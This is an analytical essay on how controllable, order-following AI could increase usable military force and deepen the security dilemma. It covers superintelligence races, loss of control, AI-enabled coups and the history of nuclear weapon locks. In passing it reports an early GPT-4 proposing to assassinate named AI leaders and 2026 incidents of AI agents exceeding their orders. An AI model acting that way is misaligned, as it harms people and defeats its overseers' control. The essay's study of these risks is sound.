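# Why AI that obeys its own government can look like a military threat to rival states

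## Intent alignment, usable force and the security dilemma

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it aims to prevent accidents, such as a system that pursues a goal nobody chose or keeps acting after its operators tell it to stop. Governments have a further reason to want it to succeed, because an army can do little with a machine that might not follow instructions. But an obedient weapon is also easier to use, which gives other governments cause for worry, since they cannot tell from its obedience what orders it will receive.

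The worry combines AI research's account of what alignment is and whom it serves with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. That idea dates from the early Cold War and describes how states that want only to be safe can frighten one another into arming.

### Whose intentions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the definition of alignment that best fits the military case. In 2018 he proposed calling an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this property intent alignment, and he restated the definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the system's motive, not its skill, so a system that misreads a map and acts on the wrong town is still aligned if it was trying to act on the right one.

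The definition also doesn't require the operator's goals to be good. Suppose a government orders its AI system to cut off electricity to a neighbouring country's capital in January, and to keep it off until the neighbour gives up a border province. An intent-aligned system carries out the order, while a system aligned to good values refuses because it cares about the people in the capital's hospitals and flats. People call both systems "aligned", but the neighbour has reason to fear only the one that obeys.

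Alignment methods do not inherently produce well-meaning systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research can serve censors, describes them as "purpose-agnostic tools" that work for whoever chooses the values. An early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 came close to pure obedience. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2023, *Safeguarding the safeguards*). Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it shows that training a model to be helpful does not necessarily make it harmless.

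Guest and colleagues call the actor an AI system is aligned with its "principal". Here the principal is usually a government. Their "bad principal problem" is that better alignment does more harm when the principal intends harm. A government seldom thinks of itself as a bad principal, but its rivals have to allow for the possibility that it is one.

### Latent and usable capability

Training an AI weapon to follow orders can raise its usable capability, meaning what its commander can reliably get it to do on command, without changing its latent capability, meaning what it could do if fully drawn out. For example, a swarm of attack drones may be meant to fly to a given area, strike the targets its commander has named and turn back if called off. At first it follows its orders in 60 missions out of 100, and in the other 40 it strikes something else or ignores the recall. After more training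 it follows its orders in 99. The drones have the same range and explosives as before and are no better at finding and hitting things, so their latent capability is unchanged, but their usable capability has risen a great deal.

Usable force has risen by proportionally more than the increase in reliability from 60% to 99%, because military plans combine missions. If a plan needs five missions to go as ordered, and each succeeds or fails independently, the less reliable swarm completes the plan about 8 times in 100 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08) and the more reliable one about 95 times (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). With ten missions, the figures are less than 1 in 100 and about 90 in 100.

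Reliability also affects what kinds of force a government can consider, because limited strikes and credible threats depend on control more than total war does. In an all-out war, a commander might send the 60-per-cent swarm anyway, since almost any damage to the enemy helps. The same commander would be unlikely to send it to destroy a single radar station as a warning, because a stray attack on a nearby hospital could start the war the warning was meant to prevent.

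Alignment explains only part of such a gain, and the size of that part depends on how alignment is defined. Some of the 40 failures may come from poor sensors or jammed radio links. On Christiano's definition, fixing those makes the swarm more competent but no more aligned. Guest and colleagues define alignment more broadly, as the extent to which a system acts in the way its developer intended, so most of the gain counts as alignment. They conclude that a better-aligned system is "straightforwardly more useful" to its developer. On the narrower definition, alignment adds usable force only where disobedience was limiting it.

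### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz gave the dilemma its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He considers groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has to worry about attack, so it acquires power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. The result is what Herz calls a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation," which fear is enough to start even if no group wants conquest.

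Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asks when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a state that protects itself often threatens other states. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever Britain intended, a navy of that size was also an "instrument of coercion", because it could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

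According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the balance between attack and defence, which has two parts. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attacking forces, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether a state does better to strike first or to wait with the forces it already has, which mainly affects crises. The second variable is whether arms that protect a state look different from arms used to attack. A state cannot use a fortress to invade its neighbour, but heavy mobile guns are especially valuable to a state that plans to break through fortresses. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

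| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma; aggression is possible, but there is warning of it | Doubly stable |

Experts disagree about whether controllable AI would favour attack or defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect the reasons to expect an advantage for attackers. AI might help to invent new biological weapons, find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Such a defence would help an attacker because nuclear deterrence depends on both sides' cities being exposed, and a state that could protect its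 own cities could attack without fearing retaliation. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would struggle to overcome them.

That dispute is about AI in general, whereas the question here is only about control. Better control probably helps the side that strikes first somewhat more than it helps the defender. Defenders do benefit, since an air-defence battery that never fires on airliners is more useful than one that sometimes does. But a surprise attack on a nuclear power would need a great many things to go right at once, and the drone swarm calculation suggests that such plans gain the most from reliability.

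Controllable AI clearly belongs with the arms whose offensive and defensive forms look alike. Jervis treats immobility as the clearest mark of a defensive weapon, because an immobile weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Obedient software has no such mark. A system that searches its own government's networks for weaknesses to fix can also search another government's networks for weaknesses to exploit. Offensive arms normally take time to build, which gives neighbours warning, but a government can switch an obedient AI system from defence to attack by changing its instructions.

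Jervis discusses a similar case from the 1970s, when the American defence secretary James Schlesinger wanted to be able to make limited, controlled nuclear strikes on selected targets. Jervis agreed with Schlesinger that this would not let the United States disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. But he argued that finer control over the force the United States already had would still make the Soviet Union less secure, because the United States could use that control to answer a limited Soviet strike or to force changes in its own favour. Even if Moscow trusted the government then in Washington, it had no guarantee about later ones.

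Controllable AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, and in the worst cell if attackers turn out to have the advantage.

### The argument in premises

The argument that a rival should fear a state's progress in alignment runs as follows.

1. Alignment raises usable capability. The better a system follows its principal's intentions, the more force the principal can rely on.
2. A rival cannot tell peaceful from aggressive intent by looking at alignment, because peaceful and aggressive governments both want systems that obey.
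3. The rival loses more from the added usable force than it gains from the lower danger of accidents.

So a gain in safety for one state makes another less secure. This conclusion depends on premise 3, an easily overlooked step, because a drone swarm that no longer attacks at random benefits everyone within its range.

Premise 1 does not follow from the meaning of "alignment". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that, other things being equal, more alignment lowers the risk that an AI system seizes power and raises the risk that people misuse it. It adds that alignment comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to turn on its makers but not enough to make catastrophic misuse likely. This is less reassuring for more powerful systems, since a single successful misuse might be a catastrophe. How much usable force a given technique adds therefore has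 to be settled by evidence. The relevant evidence includes the training of OpenAI's model InstructGPT, the locks that the United States put on its nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese military thinking, which shows whether armed forces treat control as a condition of use.

Premise 2 is the best supported of the three, at least as far as alignment alone is concerned. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states, and they find two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift, is that a country's conduct while others can still resist it is poor evidence of its conduct once it is far stronger. The second, the type shift, is that a government's aims change as its personnel change, and the prospect of dominance may itself change them. A rival may also misjudge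 who the principal is. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind to play the board game Go, which found that they treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. AI also "escapes easy counting," as Rendall and colleagues put it, so a rival cannot rely on counts as it can with planes and missiles.

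A government can still offer another kind of evidence. Patell and Guest discuss costly signals, which are acts that require a real sacrifice and so convince a rival more than words do. They also list writing sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, as a possible measure. A system trained to refuse the order to black out the neighbour's capital would reassure the neighbour, provided the neighbour could check the training and trust it to last. Published scores on safety tests bear on premise 2 because they are among the few things about a foreign system that outsiders can see. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic also bears on this premise because it raises the question of whose intentions a military system serves.

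Premise 3 is the weakest, and a small calculation shows what it depends on. Let *a* be the chance in a given year that the system attacks the rival without orders, *u* the chance that its government orders an attack, and *r* the chance that the system carries the order out. If both kinds of attack do the same damage, the rival's expected loss is proportional to

*a* + *u* × *r*.

Suppose that alignment work lowers *a* from 5% to 1% and raises *r* from 60% to 99%. The rival gains 4 percentage points of safety from the fall in accidents and loses 39 points times *u*, so it is worse off only if *u* is above 0.04 ÷ 0.39, or about 10%. The figures are invented, but any figures of this kind give a level of suspicion above which a rival should fear the other side's progress rather than welcome it.

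A reliable weapon is more tempting to use, so *u* may rise along with *r*, giving the rival reason for fear at a lower threshold of initial suspicion. The threshold may also fall because alignment work reduces accidents by less than expected, since an owner who trusts a system deploys it more widely, sometimes before it is safe enough for everyone else. A larger possible accident raises the threshold. If an unordered attack would do ten times the damage of an ordered one, the gain from fewer accidents in the example is 40 points, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 39. With *u* held fixed, the rival is then better off however hostile it believes the other government to be. Rendall and colleagues take accidents on that scale seriously, warning that a race to superintelligence could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether.

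The incidents of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their orders are relevant to premise 3 because they give some idea of how large *a* can be. The papers on a superintelligence race are also relevant to it, and they consider extreme cases of both kinds of harm. Proposals to share alignment research test the conclusion, since a state that followed them would help make its rival's systems more obedient to the rival.

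## Controlled superintelligence as a threat to other states

An obedient superintelligence might let a government dictate terms to every other country, a much greater advantage than the help an obedient drone swarm could give it in winning a battle. Writers on a possible race to superintelligence disagree about how rivals would react. Some conclude that other states would fear a superintelligence under its owner's full control almost as much as one that nobody controlled.

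### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to go further and build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It takes two assumptions from people who want to race and examines what else follows from them, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or that it would win wars.

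The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or disarm any rival. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a sudden jump in military capability, because a gradual rise would give other states time to catch up or interfere. The state would also need a way around nuclear deterrence.

The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. Supporters of a race also rely on this assumption, because China would not be competing to build superintelligence if it saw no value in it.

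If both assumptions hold, a state that races to build superintelligence faces the risk of war, then of losing control of the AI, and then of a dangerous concentration of power at home.

The risk of war arises before the system is finished, because that is when a rival has to act. If China expected an American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories. It might use only cyberattacks or conventional missiles, judging that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

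A state racing to build superintelligence might hope to avoid war for any of three reasons, and Katzke and Futerman object to each. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, but its buildings, electricity use, suppliers and staff would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves and see no need to attack, but a race that close would leave no time to spare for safety.

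Secrecy also creates a dilemma. If foreign spies can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the rival keeps pace and the lead brings little advantage. If they can't, the rival may turn to force, and a project concentrated at one site is easier to destroy.

The next danger is that the builders lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if the system would give a decisive military advantage, losing control of it is both worse and more likely. It is worse because no army could stop the system. It is more likely because a sudden jump in capability leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. A race adds to the problem by drawing people and money away from research on control.

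Even if the United States avoids war and builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. Whoever gives the orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States has over the rest of the world. They think a race meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end liberal democracy in the United States.

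### What solving control would change

Solving the control problem would remove the danger that a superintelligence escapes its builder's control, but not the danger that its builder uses it against other states. China would still have reason to attack an American project, because the United States might use the finished system to disarm China and could rely on an obedient system to do so. An uncontrollable system would also threaten the United States, so China could hope that Washington would stop the project for its own sake, but it would lose that hope if the control problem were solved.

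*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control of it at 10%. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. American leaders regard loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad for their country. A government that wants to keep its own risk low will therefore build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though building puts everyone's survival at risk.

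Changing one number in the example shows the role of alignment. If the risk of losing control were 30%, the same government would wait. If research then lowered that risk to 10%, the government would start the project. The world's risk of an accident would go from at most 20% to 10% plus any risk added by China's response, so it could rise or fall. But China's risk of facing an American superintelligence would rise from zero to near certainty.

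The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the risk of misalignment is a reason to race. In 2024 he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not launch a preventive war, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. Beijing would see a pause to perfect alignment as the last step before the United States intimidated or disarmed it.

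Because Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, they nevertheless think that states can avoid it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices, using Katzke and Futerman's numbers in the order that fits their argument.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
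|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice here only if the other state also races (the right-hand column), whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better whatever the other state did. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be for everyone, the less trust states need in order to hold back.

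The result depends heavily on the low value of 2 for racing alone, which reflects all three dangers. If alignment research removed the danger of losing control, that value would rise. If it rose to 8 and nothing else changed, a state would need to be more than 33% confident that its rival was holding back for holding back to be its own better choice. If it rose above 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

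Katzke and Futerman could answer that war and the concentration of power would keep the value of racing low even if the control problem were solved. The risk of war may well do so, but the concentration of power is a weaker deterrent because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

Katzke and Futerman also expect much of the trust to come from inspection. Research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman suggests that arms control treaties often fail because letting inspectors see enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this may change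 if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not whether the system inside obeys its owner or what the owner will order it to do. Such inspection could support an agreement not to build superintelligence, but it would do little to reassure a rival about a superintelligence that already existed.

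### Bad principals and loyal machines

Guest and colleagues, discussing the bad principal problem, argue that unreliable AI gives other countries some protection because even a malicious government has reason to be careful with it. Better alignment reduces that protection by making the AI safer for such a government to use. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses aligned AI for mass surveillance and to entrench its power.

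When a company offers a chatbot to the public, aligning the model well with the company protects outsiders from users, because the model will refuse a customer who wants help with a biological weapon. A government that runs its own military AI is both the principal and the user, so alignment gives outsiders no such protection from its orders.

Human soldiers and officials sometimes stand in a ruler's way. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group or even one person might use advanced AI to seize power, points out that even dictators depend on others today because military force requires personnel. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general can warn the opposition. A ruler whose AI systems did those jobs would need the cooperation of far fewer people. According to the report, heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt such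 a coup, which could happen in established democracies.

The report is about power at home, but a government's dependence on people's cooperation can also restrain it abroad. A neighbour that fears invasion can hope that conscripts will desert, that officers will object to an illegal order, or that voters will turn against the war as soldiers die. An army of loyal machines would weaken all of these restraints. The neighbour would have less protection even if the machines fought no better than the soldiers they replaced.

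Katzke and Futerman suggest building a superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as people might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Such a system would no longer be fully intent-aligned, which might reassure a neighbour, but a government in a race would have a strong incentive to leave the principles out.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a second way that progress on alignment can make outsiders less safe. At low levels of alignment, a developer will not release a system that is likely to cause a disaster, if only because the disaster would hurt the developer too. At very high levels, accidents are rare and release is fairly safe for everyone, unless the developer intends harm. They call the range between these levels the dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for its owner to use but not safe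 enough for everyone else. The owner receives most of the benefit, while other people bear much of the risk.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the valley and the bad principal problem fit together. A state gains 10 if its AI obeys and loses 90 if it does not. If *r* is the probability that the system obeys, the state expects 10*r* − 90(1 − *r*), which is positive only when *r* is above 0.9. It therefore deploys the system once reliability passes 0.9. Rivals suffer deliberate harm when the system obeys and accidental harm when it does not, so their expected harm is

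*r* × deliberate harm + (1 − *r*) × accidental harm.

Suppose a restrained government would deliberately do its rivals 5 units of harm, but its AI system could do them 50 by accident. An aggressive government would deliberately do 20 units of harm, and an accident would add only 5.

| Reliability | What the state expects to gain | Harm to rivals from the restrained government | Harm to rivals from the aggressive government |
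|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | −1, so it does not deploy | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 9.05 | 18.65 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 5.45 | 19.85 |

Rivals of both governments lose when reliability passes 0.9, because the system then comes into use and they had no need to fear it before. After that, each further improvement benefits the restrained government's rivals, who have more to fear from accidents than from deliberate harm, but slightly hurts the aggressive government's rivals, for whom deliberate harm is the greater threat.

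Comparing the state's gain with its rivals' loss gives the width of the valley. For the restrained government, the gain exceeds the loss once reliability passes about 0.966, so the valley runs from 0.9 to about 0.966. For the aggressive government, the valley never ends, because even with a perfectly reliable system the state gains only 10 while its rivals lose 20. Better alignment can therefore get a state out of the valley only if the state does not intend to do too much harm once its system is reliable.

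A race widens the valley by making it worse for a state to wait. Suppose falling behind has a value of −30 for the state. It will then deploy whenever its expected result is better than −30, which happens once reliability passes 0.6. At a reliability of 0.61, the restrained government's system does its rivals 22.55 units of expected harm, more than twice as much as at 0.91. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The state in this example would accept a risk of nearly 40%.

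The calculation leaves out any benefits to rivals, such as cheaper medicines or new trade. If these were large enough, rivals would welcome deployment at some level of reliability. The calculation also assumes that the state knows how reliable its system is. Guest and colleagues note that a developer who misjudges this can enter the valley without realising it, and that a very capable system may be dangerous during training, before anyone decides to deploy it.

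Guest and colleagues' main remedy for the valley is a licensing regime, in which a regulator can block a system that is safe enough for its developer but not for society. To keep powerful AI from bad principals, they propose that governments control access to large computing clusters. They remain confident that alignment work can do much more good than harm if its supporters deal with these problems. But both remedies fit companies far better than rival states, because governments have authority over companies. No regulator can refuse the United States or China a licence, because there is no higher authority over states, and this is also what produces the security dilemma.

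### Whether deterrence would fail

The larger fears in *The Manhattan Trap* depend on superintelligence being able to defeat nuclear deterrence, and James Fearon's doubts that it could are the most direct challenge to them. If he is right that countermeasures would keep submarines hidden and let missiles get through, controlling a superintelligence would not give a state a decisive military advantage. That would weaken China's reason to attack an American project and the United States' reason to race.

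Rendall and colleagues report other grounds for doubt. Sceptics point out that an idea still has to go through procurement and production before it becomes a weapon. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. AI might also make some nuclear forces easier to protect. All this makes a sudden jump less likely. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires such a jump, since a state that saw a new weapon coming would have time to prepare.

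Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if people cannot now conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses superintelligence altogether, but it does not show that nuclear deterrence would fail. Rendall and colleagues do not claim to know whether it would, and they compare people speculating about the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

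Fearon's objection weakens the case for this danger but does not refute it, for two reasons. First, a state can gain from reliable force without disarming its rival, as the Soviet Union's reasons for disliking limited nuclear options showed. Second, governments act on what they believe, so a rival could start a war because it thought the other side's superintelligence was likely enough to work. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded.

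### Whether rivals would strike first

States have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to regard it as science fiction. An attack might not end the programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, although *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, relies on threats to sabotage a rival's project. The leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.

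They also give reasons why this restraint might break down. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An attack would be more likely if the other side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis could turn into a war for other reasons. The risk of attack is therefore probably low while superintelligence seems remote, but it could rise quickly once superintelligence seems close. An announcement that someone had solved alignment might make it seem close.

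Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing at all, because it does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper on bad principals and concludes that American actors have constructed the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. If so, the United States has more reason for trust than supporters of a race suppose, and on Katzke and Futerman's numbers it should hold back. But China may start to race if it comes to believe the American story. It could find support for that story in American writing, such as the 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

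*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than either paper. It argues that other countries might bomb data centres even if everyone knew the AI inside was aligned, because they would not share the values it was aligned with. The author imagines someone about to switch on an aligned AGI while every person on Earth files past, learns what it will do and is given a gun, and guesses that the person at the switch would be shot dead before the hundredth visitor.

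The story captures how it might feel to live under someone else's AI, but it is a poor guide to how governments behave, since they have usually endured hostile neighbours without attacking them. The post's military argument is stronger. Even an AGI no smarter than people could give a country an almost entirely robotic army and perhaps a defence against nuclear missiles, and neighbouring states would notice both.

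One reader replied that the same reasoning would count industrialisation as an act of aggression. If Google built an AI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted. The reader argued that building AGI is aggressive mainly when other countries have good reasons not to deploy such systems themselves, because they will then be unable to defend themselves later and have to act early. The reader added that if every new technology justified a first strike, governments would almost always have an excuse for one.

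The author accepted that a slow build-up of AI would be less dramatic, but argued that AGI differs from earlier inventions because an army of aligned machines, unlike a human army, cannot mutiny. The author also doubted that a state could tell whether a rival's AI was safe, since it would have to trust the rival not to have made a mistake.

A rival's fear depends partly on whether it can use aligned AI too. If only one side can make its systems obey, the other must either deploy systems it can't trust or face reliable ones without deploying its own. Each side has a defence if both can do this, but each also has a more usable weapon.

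### Many governments with obedient systems

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), also on LessWrong, Seth Herd considers what happens when several groups have an AGI that follows orders. He expects the first AGIs to work this way, because the people in charge like power and because following instructions is probably easier to train than good values. The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building one, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, this would require sabotage followed by constant surveillance, and it might end in nuclear war. The owner may well hesitate, and the number of obedient AGIs will grow.

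Herd argues that someone will eventually order an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. He compares the situation, in which the first to attack would probably win, to a prisoner's dilemma played only once by a steadily growing number of players.

A reader objected that if the first attack wins, the attacker can prevent others from building AGI, so a pivotal act cannot be as hard as Herd says. Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst actor is the most likely to attempt one, because decent people would be slow to order an AGI to build a robot army in secret.

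Herd's reply means that the average government's intentions are not a good guide to the danger states pose to one another. Suppose that each government with an obedient AGI has a 2% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, independently of the others. With three such governments, the chance that at least one orders an attack is about 6% a year. With nine, the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, it is about 17%. Better alignment would not lower these chances, and it would make any attack they ordered more likely to succeed.

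Herd acknowledges that the nuclear comparison also counts against him, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and the world has survived so far. His argument depends on two assumptions, that attackers would have a large advantage and that they could improve their systems in secret. Anyone who accepts Fearon's view of countermeasures will doubt at least the first. After discussing the post with readers, Herd concluded that the world could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to control an AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. Other governments might find that hard to distinguish from conquest, since another country's AGI would be shutting down their projects.

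Some writers on the same forums extend the argument to any organisation that wants power. They argue that methods for controlling AI help whoever is most determined to control others, and some conclude that researchers should keep those methods private. Critics answer that without such methods the AI itself may gain power, which would be little better. They add that some kinds of safety research help power-seekers much more than other kinds do.

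The critics have a good case if the choice is between human control and none, but a government that fears its neighbour is comparing a superintelligence that obeys the neighbour with one that obeys nobody. It may reasonably regard both as disasters, and which it fears more will depend on how it expects the neighbour to behave.

Another of Herd's readers proposed giving AI systems an artificial conscience, modelled on a good and wise person's, so that they would refuse the worst orders. A different reader objected that nobody agrees on which values are correct, and that the values might be impossible to change once a superintelligence had adopted them. This objection is especially strong between states, because an AI system with a conscience written in Washington might refuse an American president's order to carry out a massacre but still obey an order to overthrow the government in Beijing.

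## Locks on nuclear weapons: a safety device that also made weapons easier to use

In the early 1960s the United States began putting coded locks, known as permissive action links, on its nuclear weapons so that nobody could set one off without permission from above. American generals resisted the locks at first but later accepted them, partly because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front. Over the next four decades the United States also had to decide whether to help the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan lock their own weapons. These are among the few real cases in which a government could make another country's most dangerous weapons safer but had reason to wonder whether it would also make them easier to use.

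### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic difficulty of commanding nuclear weapons the always/never problem. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never go off without it. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. A bomber crew with a live bomb and no need to call headquarters can carry out an order even after the enemy has cut the telephone lines, but the same crew could start a war by itself. Moving the bomb to a guarded depot makes that much harder, but also makes the crew more likely to respond late or not at all.

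Military planners call the "always" half positive control, and the American armed forces still measure it. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a US Strategic Command testing instruction, the services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit the weapon. A warhead that would work perfectly still does badly on this measure if the order does not reach the crew. The measure is close to what an AI developer would call usable capability, while the warhead's explosive power is part of its latent capability.

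The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

### What the locks prevent and how they work

The immediate worry was Western Europe, where the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces to deter a Soviet invasion. Under American law, only the president could decide to use them, but members of Congress who investigated doubted that American control was strong enough. President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to allied forces while his advisers looked for a remedy.

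The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four aims that a lock might serve, from the technically easiest to the hardest.

| Aim | What Wiesner expected from the equipment of 1962 |
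|---|---|
| Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon | Existing safeguards did part of this; the lock would add "probably decisive" protection |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside his technical review |
| Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle | The lock would "certainly deter" them |
| Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it | Not fully possible until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to get round the lock |

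The Atomic Energy Commission recommended fitting aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles with an electromechanical lock that would keep the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs could not be fitted with this lock quickly, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to explode. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that soldiers might carry it to the front.

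Wiesner set out five options. The cheapest would cost $2.9 million and cover the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on quick alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost $23.4 million and which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) then gave the work top priority.

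Most details of later locks are secret, but the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin pieced together a likely design from public documents in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). In his account, the lock most probably controls switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators, and a tamper-resistant skin keeps a thief from bypassing it. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

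Bellovin distinguishes the lock from another device in the same weapon, which guards against accidents. That device checks for a 24-bit signal so distinctive that a fire or a crash is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance. The pattern is not secret, because knowing it would not make such an accident more likely. The lock has to keep out people, so its code must stay secret, although its general principle can be public.

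### How a lock adds usable force

Some generals resented the suggestion that their men were untrustworthy and feared that a lock would fail at the wrong moment. Wiesner wrote in his memo that he thought the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. The remaining risk was that a unit would get the order to fire but not the code.

The size of that risk depends on how the code reaches the unit. Suppose an order gets through 95 times in 100. If the code comes in the same message, the lock doesn't lower that rate. If the code comes by a separate, equally reliable route, the unit receives both about 90 times in 100 (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Wiesner pointed out that headquarters must be able to send a "go code" anyway to have any control at all. In an emergency, it could also release the lock's code to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to act as before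 the lock existed.

A lock need not reduce a nuclear weapon's readiness, and it can let commanders put the weapon in more places. According to Bellovin, the generals came to support the locks because they could now place short-range nuclear weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

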